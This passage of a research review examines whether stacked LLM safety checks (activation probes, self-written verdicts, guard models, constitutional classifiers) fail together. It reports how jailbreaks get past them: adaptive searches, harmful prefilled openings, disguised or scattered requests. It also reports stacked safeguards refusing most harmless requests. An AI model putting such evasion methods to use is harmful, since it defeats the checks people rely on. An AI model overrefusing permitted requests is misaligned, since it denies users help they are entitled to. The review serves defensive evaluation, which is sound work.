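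On the over-refusal test XSTest, the probe flagged 0.4% of Gemma-2's replies, rethinking flagged 6.2%, and asking the model directly whether its reply was harmful flagged 20.6%. These figures count only the replies that the checks flagged. Gemma-2 refused 14.0% of the requests even without a check, and a check that stops replies cannot reduce those refusals. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of replies.

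The probe also withstood most fine-tuning. Fifty updates on ordinary instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma-2's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. The probe still stopped over 99% of these cases after 1,000 updates. But 200 updates raised the success rate of an attack that rewrites requests from 2% to 42% against the probe. Running the check without the fine-tuned changes reduced this to 28%.

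Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the reply is. A separate safety model of similar size needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to read 10,000 tokens. Rethinking requires more computation than the probe. Generating 20 trial tokens for every 100 in the reply increases the number of tokens generated by up to 20%, and checking every 25 tokens could increase it by 80%. With either variant, a user who sees the reply as it appears may read some harmful text before the next check. Someone who runs the weights can also switch the checks off.

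### Training a signal for the purpose

The header's link to refusal is a by-product of ordinary training. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) instead trained a signal specifically for safety. They argue that a model's implicit judgement of harm gets diluted because the same training also covers tone, style and phrasing.

They add a classification token at the start of the input, and a small classifier uses it to label the text benign or malicious. Training minimises

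L = L_text + λ × L_class,

where L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words and L_class is the penalty for a wrong label. A small λ, 0.1 or 0.01, keeps the classification task from dominating. The tokens of the reply can read the classification token, so its signal can influence the writing directly.

The software also updates the label during the reply. If the request looked benign, the software applies the classification token to only the latest ten tokens of the reply, not the request. This saves computation and reduces the influence of a misleading request on the check. If the label changes to malicious, the software checks a short stretch on either side of the change, so that a single alarming word does not end a harmless answer. After a short run of malicious labels, it inserts a refusal phrase for the model to continue. If the request itself looks malicious, the refusal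 comes immediately.

Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama-2 on 29,600 examples, half of them malicious. Given a harmful opening, the model trained with the signal complied with 0.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 92.7% for a version trained on the same data without it. On the test that Qi and colleagues used for recovery training, 2.1% of the model's replies were harmful after a 40-token bad start, compared with 4.5% for recovery training. The 4.5% figure comes from Qi and colleagues' paper, which scored replies differently, so the gap may not be meaningful.

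The method also worked on a finished Mistral model, where compliance after a harmful opening fell from 92.1% to 0.4%. An attack that wraps the request in nested fictional scenes still succeeded 10% of the time, down from 82%. Mistral's scores for conversation, mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, but none of those tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Li and Kim compared four schedules: one check at the start, a check every ten tokens, a check at every token, and frequent early checks that become rarer and finally stop. The tapering schedule protected the model about as well as checking every token, and it processed less than 0.2 extra tokens per token of the reply. However, the harmful text in these tests came at the start of the reply. A schedule that eventually stops checking leaves the end of a long answer unprotected, so it has the same weakness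 as shallow alignment, but later in the reply.

### Learning to write verdicts in pretraining

A model can also learn to check its own text. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and attributed the safety of the top three, two of which were gpt-oss models, to built-in reasoning and self-reflection. However, comparing finished models cannot isolate the cause. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss also mostly stopped refusing after 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

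In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested self-reflection more directly by training models from scratch. They split the pretraining text into segments of up to 100 words and used a small safety classifier to judge each one. After each segment they inserted the verdict, safe or unsafe, and the type of any harm. They added an end-of-text marker to each unsafe verdict. The models thus learned to write a verdict about every hundred words and to stop after an unsafe one. The researchers added verdicts to the fine-tuning examples in the same way.

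They argue that removing harmful text from the training data is not enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They tested this with text about an invented world of drugs and symptoms, removing every statement that named a drug as a way to cause a given harm but keeping statements about what each drug does. The model still answered up to 30.6% of the forbidden questions when given the start of a reply. Adding verdicts to the same filtered text reduced this to 7.6%.

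The main experiment used models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of real text. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful reply, depending on when the model learned to write verdicts.

| Verdicts in training | Harmful opening | Optimised attack, DirectHarm4 | Optimised attack, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
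| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Fine-tuning provided most of the benefit. Pretraining on verdicts did not help by itself, but combined with fine-tuning it cut the remaining harmful replies by two fifths to four fifths. The model's general scores stayed close to those of the version without verdicts, and it was rated slightly more helpful on 300 ordinary requests, so the verdicts did not seem to cause over-refusal on those requests.

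Fine-tuning can make a model stop writing verdicts. After a customer fine-tuned a model on harmful answers, 79.5% of its replies were harmful. The rate was 7.0% when the provider mixed 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and made every reply begin with a verdict.

### Are five checks five layers?

The number of checks is a poor measure of the protection they give. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each check misses 20% of harmful replies and a reply passes through five of them. The probability that all five miss a harmful reply is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, but this assumes that the misses are independent.

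A check can miss harm for different reasons. In a lapse, it fails this time but would probably succeed if repeated. In a misjudgement, something about the request or the reply makes it fail every time. Let m be the share of requests that the model always misjudges, and q the chance of a lapse on any other request. Then

P(all n checks miss) = m + (1 − m) × qⁿ.

If half of each check's misses are misjudgements, m is 10%. The other half are lapses spread over the remaining 90% of requests, so q is 0.10/0.90, or about 11%.

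| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half the misses are misjudgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The second check nearly halves the number of harmful replies missed, and the next three together lower the miss rate by about one percentage point. Repeating the check catches replies that an earlier check missed by chance, but not those that every check misclassifies as safe. The correlation between any two checks (φ) is only 0.44, yet five checks miss over 300 times as many harmful replies as they would if their errors were independent. The miss rate cannot fall below 10%, the same floor as in the beta-factor model with β = 0.5, where half of each check's failures have a shared cause.

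False alarms also add up. A 3,000-token reply checked every 25 tokens goes through 120 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of stopping a harmless reply, about 11% of harmless replies of this length would be cut short.

The calculation leaves out the extra text available to later checks, which can make a disguised request easier to recognise. Repeating the linear probe can help only because of this extra text, since the same text always produces the same score. The relevant m is then the share of harmful replies that still look harmless when complete.

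An adaptive attacker tries to increase that share. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that reads the early part of a reply. On Llama, the probe caught every attack that only delayed the harmful text. When attackers searched for inputs that lowered the probe's score, it caught only 65% of attacks, and 30% succeeded. Running the same probe again would not catch an input chosen to lower its score.

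### Telling lapses from misjudgements

The most direct evidence would be a record of every check on every harmful reply. Researchers could then compare how often all the checks missed with the rate expected if the misses were independent, as Knight and Leveson did for their 27 programs. If a method uses random sampling, they could also repeat a check on the same text. The result would vary between attempts if the misses were lapses, whereas a text that the check misjudges would pass almost every time.

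Another approach is to ask the model again under better conditions. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) describes such an experiment on models that accept images and use tools. After the model has used a tool and produced its final answer, the researchers discard the answer and show the original image and question again, without mentioning safety. If the model now refuses, it was able to recognise the problem but had lost track of it. If it complies again, it more likely misjudged the request.

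Zhang and colleagues count an attack as defeated if any check raises an alarm, so their scoring does not show whether the checks tend to miss the same replies. On the held-back answers, the probe's total error was below 0.5% and a third of the answers were harmful, so it can have missed at most about 1.5% of the harmful points. Two independent checks at that rate would both miss about one harmful reply in 4,400. Yet one request in 50 got past the probe on Gemma-2 under each of the four attacks, despite repeated checks. The probe seems more likely to have misjudged these replies consistently than to have missed them by chance, though the scoring also counts a harmless reply as a successful attack if no check flags it. The rates do not show whether the same request got through each time.

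Li and Kim's comparison of schedules is also ambiguous. Checking every token was hardly better than checking on the tapering schedule, which could mean that the remaining failures came from misjudgements rather than gaps between checks. But the harm in their tests came early, so the later checks may have had little left to catch.

Li and colleagues come closest to separating lapses from misjudgements. They divided the failures into replies where the model stopped writing verdicts and replies where it wrote a wrong one. The model trained on verdicts in both stages seldom stopped writing them, so most of its remaining failures came from wrong verdicts. This shows that the checks ran, but a wrong verdict could still be either a lapse or a misjudgement.

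Their other figures suggest misjudgement. The model missed 8.8% of unsafe replies in a separate classification test, and 7.5% of harmful openings led to a harmful reply. For the model that learned verdicts only in fine-tuning, the figures were 19.7% and 17.7%. If the verdicts within a reply were independent, a second verdict should have caught most of what the first missed, making the rate of harmful replies far lower than the miss rate of a single verdict. But the two tests used different requests, some replies may have been too short for a second verdict, and the scoring counted a reply as harmful even if the model stopped after a brief harmful passage.

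The model's 8.8% miss rate probably comes from the classifier that labelled the pretraining text, which missed 8.7% of unsafe replies on the same benchmarks. The nearly equal rates do not prove that both missed the same replies, but a model trained on another system's labels will tend to learn its mistakes. Those mistakes would then affect all the model's later verdicts.

Training models to give verdicts more often did not consistently reduce harmful replies. In smaller models, harmful openings led to harmful replies 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words, 27% at 200, 39% at 300 and 33% at 1,000. Changing the interval also changed what the models learned and how much text each verdict covered, so these results do not isolate the effect of repetition.

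A systematic error in a safety check can persist however often the check is repeated, until someone changes the check. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes a Google DeepMind study in which standard probes trained on short texts missed 99% of attacks in long ones. These probes averaged their signal over the whole text, which diluted the signal from a short harmful passage. A new design that used the strongest signal from any short stretch missed 3%, without training on long texts.

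## Seven safeguards around one model: how often they fail together

A model that checks its own text can repeat its mistakes, so companies also place safeguards around the model. Some screen the request, some read the network's activations, and some check the finished reply. Security researchers widely recommend stacking these safeguards, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found no earlier study measuring whether any two of them fail on different inputs. They published measurements for seven safeguards in August 2026 and heavily revised the study in November.

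### The safeguards and the search

The main target was Vicuna, an older open chat model with seven billion weights and weak safety training. The researchers repeated the work on the chat version of Llama-2 of the same size, which refuses much more readily. Their test set covered 100 kinds of harmful help that a model should refuse and 100 harmless requests on matching subjects.

For each behaviour, an adaptive search looked for an input that the safeguard would admit and that would make the model open its reply with agreement. An automated grader then judged whether the reply was harmful. The researchers ran every search three times with different random seeds, which gives 300 attempts per safeguard. They also ran a second search, which used a different method and tried a median of 24 inputs per behaviour, compared with 720 for the main one. In the table, the main search is the "large search"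 and the second is the "small search". All figures in the table are for Vicuna.

| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success, large search | Attack success, small search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks requests that contain very improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks requests with unusual surface features | 74% | 24% | 8% |
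| Early-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the activations at layer 8 | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Does the same at layer 16 | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that makes a refusal prefix more likely | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several altered copies of the request and returns a reply of the majority type, refusal or compliance | 65% | 19% | 20% |
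| Guard model | Uses a separate model to judge the request and the reply | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the large search's success rate. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, and the other five safeguards left the rate within the undefended search's margin of error (69% to 79%). Each search against a safeguard continued from the undefended search's final inputs, so it had more time to succeed. The priming prompt's 75% therefore does not mean that the prompt helped the attacker.

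The guard model did much worse against the small search than against the large one. Of the attempts that got past it, 55 succeeded only with the small search and 6 only with the large one. The small search made about a thirtieth as many tries, so greater effort cannot explain the difference. Even allowing for the head start, the guard gave little protection against the small search. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of that search's attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all.

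The likelihood filter's performance depended even more on the attack. It blocked every request that used one fixed attack, computed in advance and reused for all 100 behaviours, but it blocked none of the requests from the large search.

The grader, a safety-trained model, refused to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, most of them successful attacks. Counting those as harmless would have lowered measured attack success by 7 to 9 points for each safeguard, so the researchers passed them to a second grader, which judged 167 harmful. One of the researchers also labelled 618 replies by hand, mainly the hardest cases, and judged 494 harmful, whereas the automated graders judged 402 harmful. The true attack success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the table. Errors of this size cannot explain the gap between 3% and 74%, but they could obscure the smaller differences.

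### Three ways to ask whether safeguards fail together

Suppose one wording of a harmful request gets past a filter but not a probe, while another gets past the probe but not the filter. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on the same behaviour, but neither wording defeats both. Using the two together might block the request, unless the attacker finds a third wording that gets past both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ask separately whether a search can reach the same behaviours past each safeguard when it attacks each one alone, whether two safeguards fail on the same input, and what the full stack lets through when the search attacks all of it. The formula that combines two miss rates with φ applies only to failures on shared inputs. Answering one question does not settle the others, and the researchers think that confusing them is one reason nobody had measured the condition before.

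### Two runs of the same attack also agree

For each safeguard, the researchers listed which of the 100 behaviours the search had elicited despite it. Across the fifteen pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, the correlation (φ) between the two lists ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Taken alone, these correlations look like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But the researchers had also attacked the bare model three times and compared the resulting lists. With no safeguard present, any correlation had to come from the search, the behaviours or the grader. The average φ was 0.62. At an attack success rate of 74%, this means two runs both succeed on about 67 behaviours in 100, compared with 55 if the runs were independent.

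Five of the fifteen pairs exceeded this baseline. The largest excess was 0.026, for the two probes, which read the same network and were trained on the same examples. The three comparisons behind the baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so this excess is well within the noise. The result was the same in the small search, where the baseline was 0.30 and no pair exceeded it by more than 0.03.

The safeguards did not fail independently. With a φ of about 0.6, they failed together far more often than the product rule predicts, whatever the cause. These joint failures can't be attributed to a particular combination, such as a probe with a filter, because repeated runs of the attack agree about as well in the baseline, which has no safeguards.

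Estimating the baseline reliably took several repeat runs. On Llama-2, one pair of runs gave a baseline φ of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, which eight pairs exceeded, but the estimates varied too much to support any conclusion. An earlier version of the work also used the same random numbers for different safeguards. When two safeguards blocked nothing, the search ran identically for both, so they appeared to agree almost perfectly.

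Much of the correlation comes from the behaviours. Some kinds of harmful help are easy to get out of Vicuna and others are hard, which makes the safeguards' failures coincide in the same way that hard inputs do in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate the size of this effect by fitting

ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + u,

where P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, α depends only on the safeguard, and u depends only on the behaviour. The values of u had a standard deviation of 2.73. If an average behaviour succeeds half the time, one that is a standard deviation easier succeeds 94% of the time, and one that is a standard deviation harder succeeds 6% of the time.

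In this model, the difficulty of the behaviours is the only thing the safeguards have in common. It predicts an average φ of 0.49 across the fifteen pairs. The researchers observed 0.59, so difficulty alone could produce about 83% of the correlation. A second method controls for how often each behaviour succeeded against the bare language model. This reduces the average φ to 0.17, so the second method attributes 71% of the correlation to difficulty.

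The six pairs that include the guard model had a φ of 0.11 or less. A low φ can result from unequal strength as well as from diversity. When one safeguard lets through 3% and another 72%, φ cannot exceed about 0.11. The guard model and the likelihood filter reached that limit, so the filter apparently stopped nothing that the guard had missed.

### Safeguards that failed together by doing nothing

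For the comparison on shared inputs, the researchers ran eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare model, and gave all 800 final inputs to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of 1.00 because neither blocked any input, so this value is not evidence that their failures had a common cause.

The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 of the 800 inputs, and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. Four of the seven safeguards therefore gave almost no protection on these inputs, while the guard model blocked 786.

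The middle-layer probe blocked plain requests for 89 of the 100 harmful behaviours, but none of the 300 inputs that the large search had produced against it. The early-layer probe was better at telling apart two collections of harmless text than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests that it had largely learned to recognise topics.

Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend scoring the bare model on the same inputs as the safeguards, so that an inactive safeguard is easy to spot. A safeguard that changes nothing has a φ of 1.00 with the bare model. On Vicuna, φ with the bare model was 0.94 for the middle-layer probe, 0.65 for the priming prompt, 0.44 for the perturbation aggregator and 0.07 for the guard model. In the eighteen pairs where at most one safeguard changed how the model generated its reply, the pair's φ was within 0.04 of the lower of its two safeguards' φ values with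 the bare model, so measuring these pairs directly added very little.

The number of inputs a safeguard blocks can also be a misleading measure of how much protection it adds. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 inputs, but its φ with the bare model was 0.97, and nearly everything it blocked would have failed without it. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but its φ was 0.52 because many of those inputs would have succeeded against the bare model.

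### Attacking the assembled stack

The safeguards in the full stack act in a fixed order, and any one of them can stop the harm. The researchers attacked the full stack, a version without the guard model, and four pairs of safeguards. They compared each result with an estimate that a developer could make from separate tests, by counting only the behaviours on which the search had beaten every safeguard in that combination individually.

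| Stack around Vicuna | Let through when attacked as a whole | Estimate from separate tests | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

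If the six safeguards were independent, multiplying their separate attack success rates would predict that 14% of attacks get past the stack without the guard. The estimate from separate tests, which allows for correlation, was 47%, and this was still too low. Stacking the six safeguards improved on the best of them by about 7 points instead of the expected 17. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member.

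Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may account for some of it. A search can fail through bad luck, so if a behaviour counts only when several separate searches all succeed, one unlucky search removes it from the estimate. Two runs against the bare model each succeed on 74% of behaviours, but both succeed on only about 67%. Applied to those runs, the developer's method would show 7 percentage points of protection even though there were no safeguards. The shortfalls for the four real pairs of safeguards were 7 to 9 points.

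In the August version of the study, the error was in the opposite direction. Separate tests of the safeguards predicted that 19% of attacks would get past all six, but the search found no input that did so when they were combined. For the November version, the researchers set the blocking thresholds using outside text instead of the test's own harmless requests, which made some safeguards more permissive. They also started each search from inputs produced by the attack on the model without safeguards. The August search may have found nothing partly because it was too weak to satisfy six safeguards at once.

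With the guard model included, the stack let through 2.3% of the large search's attempts, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone. A difference that small could easily be chance. The guard alone also left little room for improvement, so the result does not rule out that extra safeguards could help a good guard.

Comparing the two searches gives a better case for stacking. The guard model held the large search to 3%, and the priming prompt held the small search to 7%. Together they might resist both, which would help an operator who faced both kinds of attacker, but this was not one of the four pairs the researchers attacked. An attacker who looked for a third method might still defeat both safeguards.

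### What the stack did to harmless requests

Bare Vicuna refused 8 of the 100 harmless requests. For 60 of them, at least one of the seven safeguards caused a refusal when tested separately. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. On another 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, the bare model refused 16% and the stack refused 99.5%.

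A stack of simple filters blocks only what at least one of them blocks, so it could not have produced those 23 extra refusals. The priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator, however, change what the model reads before it replies. Each can make the model more likely to refuse a borderline request, and together they can cause a refusal that neither would cause alone. These changes also alter the activations that the probes read.

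If the seven safeguards had refused harmless requests independently, the total would have been 81%. Separate tests gave a total of 60%, which suggests that overlap between the safeguards' refusals would limit the total when they were combined. Some of this overlap is trivial, since every safeguard inherits the bare model's own refusals. In the August version, removing the requests that the bare model refused reduced the average φ between safeguards' refusals from 0.57 to 0.06 in the pairs that could still be compared. In the assembled stack, the new refusals more than offset any reduction from overlap.

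Compared with the guard model alone, the full stack refused 57 more harmless requests in every 100 and gave no measurable extra protection against the large search. The researchers chose these seven safeguards to measure them and did not recommend the combination as a product. The harmless requests resemble the harmful ones in subject, so refusals would be rarer in everyday use. Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how often the stack would refuse OR-Bench requests. In the separate tests, 90% of those requests were refused by at least one safeguard, but the stack refused 99.5%.

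Other combinations of safeguards have reduced usefulness less. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one set cut attack success by 82% and usefulness by 7% on average. With safeguards added at two further stages, the average reductions were 97% and 9%. These results come from the paper's own tests and do not measure how often the safeguards failed together, but they show that a well-chosen combination need not make a model nearly unusable.

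*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) stacked two defences around a model that reads images as well as text. Adding the second defence cut attack success from 72% to 55% and left over-refusal at 64%, still too high to deploy under the paper's limit of 35%. The combination stopped 25 behaviours that had succeeded against the first defence alone, but let through 8 that the first had stopped. If the defences had only blocked or admitted requests, adding one could not have let anything new through.

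### The same stack around Llama-2

Llama-2 on its own gave harmful replies to 15% of the large search's attempts. With all seven safeguards in place, all 300 attempts failed. The protected model also refused all 100 matched harmless requests and all 400 from OR-Bench. But Llama-2 on its own had already refused half of the matched requests and 88% of the OR-Bench ones, so it was a poor choice for studying how much stacking safeguards increases refusals of harmless requests.

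Without the guard model, the stack let through 6.3% of attempts. The estimate from separate tests was 1.3%, which made the stack look safer than it was, as on Vicuna. The priming prompt, the best single safeguard in this stack, let through 5.3% on its own, so the other five added no measurable protection.

When the search attacked Llama-2 through the perturbation aggregator, the attack success rate was 50%, more than three times the undefended rate. Most of the difference arose because this search found inputs that also worked unusually well on the bare model, where 42% succeeded, compared with 53% through the aggregator. The gap between 42% and 53% could be chance.

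The aggregator could also do harm. It has the model answer several altered copies of the request and follows the majority, on the assumption that small alterations will break an attack and restore refusal. If the alterations instead break the model's tendency to refuse, the model will comply with most copies and the aggregator will return a harmful answer. The refusal counts were consistent with this explanation but did not establish it.

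The Llama-2 results also show a general limit of the method. φ is undefined if a safeguard never fails, and unreliable if it fails only once or twice in 100 attempts. Shared failures are therefore hardest to measure among strong safeguards, where operators most need to know about them.

### Do the safeguards share a weakness in the opening tokens?

All seven safeguards protect the same network, so shallow alignment in that network could weaken them all. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected this to explain why the safeguards fail together. An input that moves the network away from its usual refusal might also confuse a probe or still work after small alterations. In that case, adding more safeguards would not remove the shared weakness.

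Their measurements do not require this explanation, because the difficulty of the behaviours accounts for most of the correlation and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeds the baseline. Some of the remaining correlation could come from how the benchmark's requests were written, or from using the same grader for every safeguard.

The measurements do not rule the explanation out either, because the baseline contains the same network. If shallow alignment makes certain behaviours easy to obtain, the search will obtain them in every run, with or without safeguards, and the analysis will classify them as easy. Adjusting for difficulty then removes the effect of shallow alignment along with every other reason a behaviour might be easy.

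To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change the network and keep the safeguards fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed predict that if the shared network is responsible, deeper alignment should make the safeguards' failures less correlated. Their two target models don't test this cleanly, because attack success also differed greatly between them and Llama-2's own alignment is shallow. The average φ for safeguard pairs without the guard was 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.29 on Llama-2, but after adjustment for difficulty the two were nearly equal, at 0.17 and 0.19. A closer comparison would use the same Llama-2 model before and after recovery training, with attacks that succeed fairly often against both versions.

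The priming prompt gives more direct evidence about protecting the opening. On Vicuna, it made no difference to the large search, but it cut the small search's success from 22% to 7% and the fixed attack's from 32% to 13%. On Llama-2, it cut the large search's success from 15% to 5%. Both searches tried to make the model open with agreement, which the prompt was meant to prevent. The large search had made that opening almost certain on bare Vicuna but was far from doing so on bare Llama-2.

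This pattern suggests that strengthening the opening helps until an attacker has enough time to overcome it. But a prompt is a weak way to strengthen the opening, since the model only reads it as part of its input. We therefore can't tell from this result how SafeDecoding, which directly changes the probabilities of the first two tokens, would perform against the same search. The study also covers only single requests to small models, and each search used one fixed method, whereas an attacker could switch between methods.

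### Different mechanisms and model-based judges

Safeguards that do not depend on a language model's judgement may be less likely to share its errors. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that pairs of one rule-based and one model-based check failed almost independently, with a median φ of 0.01, while pairs of model-based checks had a median φ of 0.43. Those checks faced no adaptive attacker, and formal tests did not establish that the mixed pairs were independent. The missing attacker matters because an attacker can search for inputs that satisfy a rule. The large search found such inputs for Vicuna's likelihood filter, which also used a simple numerical rule, and the filter then added no protection.

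Studies of models as judges, outside the setting of safeguards, also find that their errors coincide. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, a standard formula for the number of independent judges to which they are equivalent is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average φ of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

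*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. Errors were less correlated between different models (0.24 on average) than between two judges that differed only in their training seed (0.36 to 0.39).

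## Classifiers outside the model and the failures they share with it

Companies that run a model on their own servers can add safeguards like the guard model, the only one of the seven that stopped most of the large search's attempts. Anthropic has described its own safeguards in two papers, both about requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A classifier with separate weights could still work when the model fails to refuse, depending on what the classifier reads and what has to happen before it runs.

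### One classifier for the request, one for the reply

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed two classifiers around a Claude model. One reads the request before the model answers. The other reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates at every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply. Both classifiers are language models, fine-tuned on examples that another model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. To cover a new danger, the researchers add it to the list and generate more examples.

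They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most questions in a dangerous field. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attacks, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the response.

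The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more practical version. In automated tests with new attacks, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts to get information about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone. The model alone let through 86%, and the classifiers missed at most about 6% of those. The 6% rate is the important one for a backup layer, because it covers only attempts that the model itself failed to refuse. However, nobody had adapted these attacks to the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

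### A probe first, then a second model

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in this design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through harmless text, so the input classifier had nothing obvious to block. Others got the model to disguise its answer, which the output classifier could not always interpret because it never saw the request. Such methods also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%.

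The researchers first replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the request and reply together. It cost half as much again to run, so they looked for a way to use it less often. The final system has two stages. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes, a linear probe reads the model's activations and scores the exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the text to a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It then combines the two scores:

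z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The system blocks the exchange if z is high enough. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real traffic for a month without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all requests.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
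|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counted as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got the final system to answer all eight in that much detail. Experts outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two text classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

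The last system clearly saves computation, but the evidence that it is more robust rests on very few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems were equally robust, there would still be about a 15% chance that the last one had no more than one of their 14 vulnerabilities. The protected model, the questions and the prizes also changed between tests. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but its own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the probe.

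### What the probe shares with the model

A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, even a small text classifier needs about 20,000 times as much computation per token as a probe.

Training it is harder than it looks, because the labels describe whole exchanges while the probe has to judge unfinished ones. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and the probe should not learn to raise an alarm at the beginning. The researchers therefore weight the penalty at token t by

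w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the probe's score there, averaged over 16 tokens, the sum runs over all the scored tokens, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. If the score is −3 early in a harmful exchange and 2 later, the later token gets about 148 times as much weight. The probe thus pays almost nothing for treating the beginning as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting makes a single confident false alarm expensive.

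To see whether the probe and the text classifiers make different mistakes, the researchers compared their scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute. Reading activations instead of text apparently makes a classifier's mistakes somewhat different, even with the same training examples. But these attacks were not aimed at the probe, and the researchers tuned the combinations on the same data they used to test them. Agreement between scores also doesn't measure how often both classifiers miss the same harmful exchange.

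The order of the two stages limits the benefit of this diversity. The text classifier reads only what the probe escalates, so a harmful exchange that the probe scores too low gets through even if the text classifier would have caught it. If the probe fails to escalate 2% of harmful exchanges, no improvement to the text classifier can bring the system's miss rate below 2%. A low threshold for escalation helps, since the probe can escalate about 110 exchanges for every one that the system refuses.

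Averaging the scores also means that neither classifier can block an escalated exchange alone. If the probe gives a score of 1 and the text classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.8, so the text classifier's score outweighs the probe's even if the probe is right.

When the model fails to refuse a harmful request, whether the system still stops the reply therefore depends on why the model failed. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Ministral showed that a model can comply even when its activations indicate harm, and a probe can stop such a reply. But if a disguised request leaves no sign of harm in the activations, the refusal and the probe fail together, and the text classifier never runs. The earlier system with two text classifiers doesn't depend on the model's activations, but it costs eight times as much. Sending the text classifier a small random sample of the exchanges that the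 probe passes would be cheaper, and would at least show how often the probe misses harm that is detectable in the text.

The probe and the text classifier also learned from examples based on the same constitution. If its writers leave out a danger, neither classifier learns to detect it. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had the same weakness because they all followed one specification.

### Who may write the start of a reply

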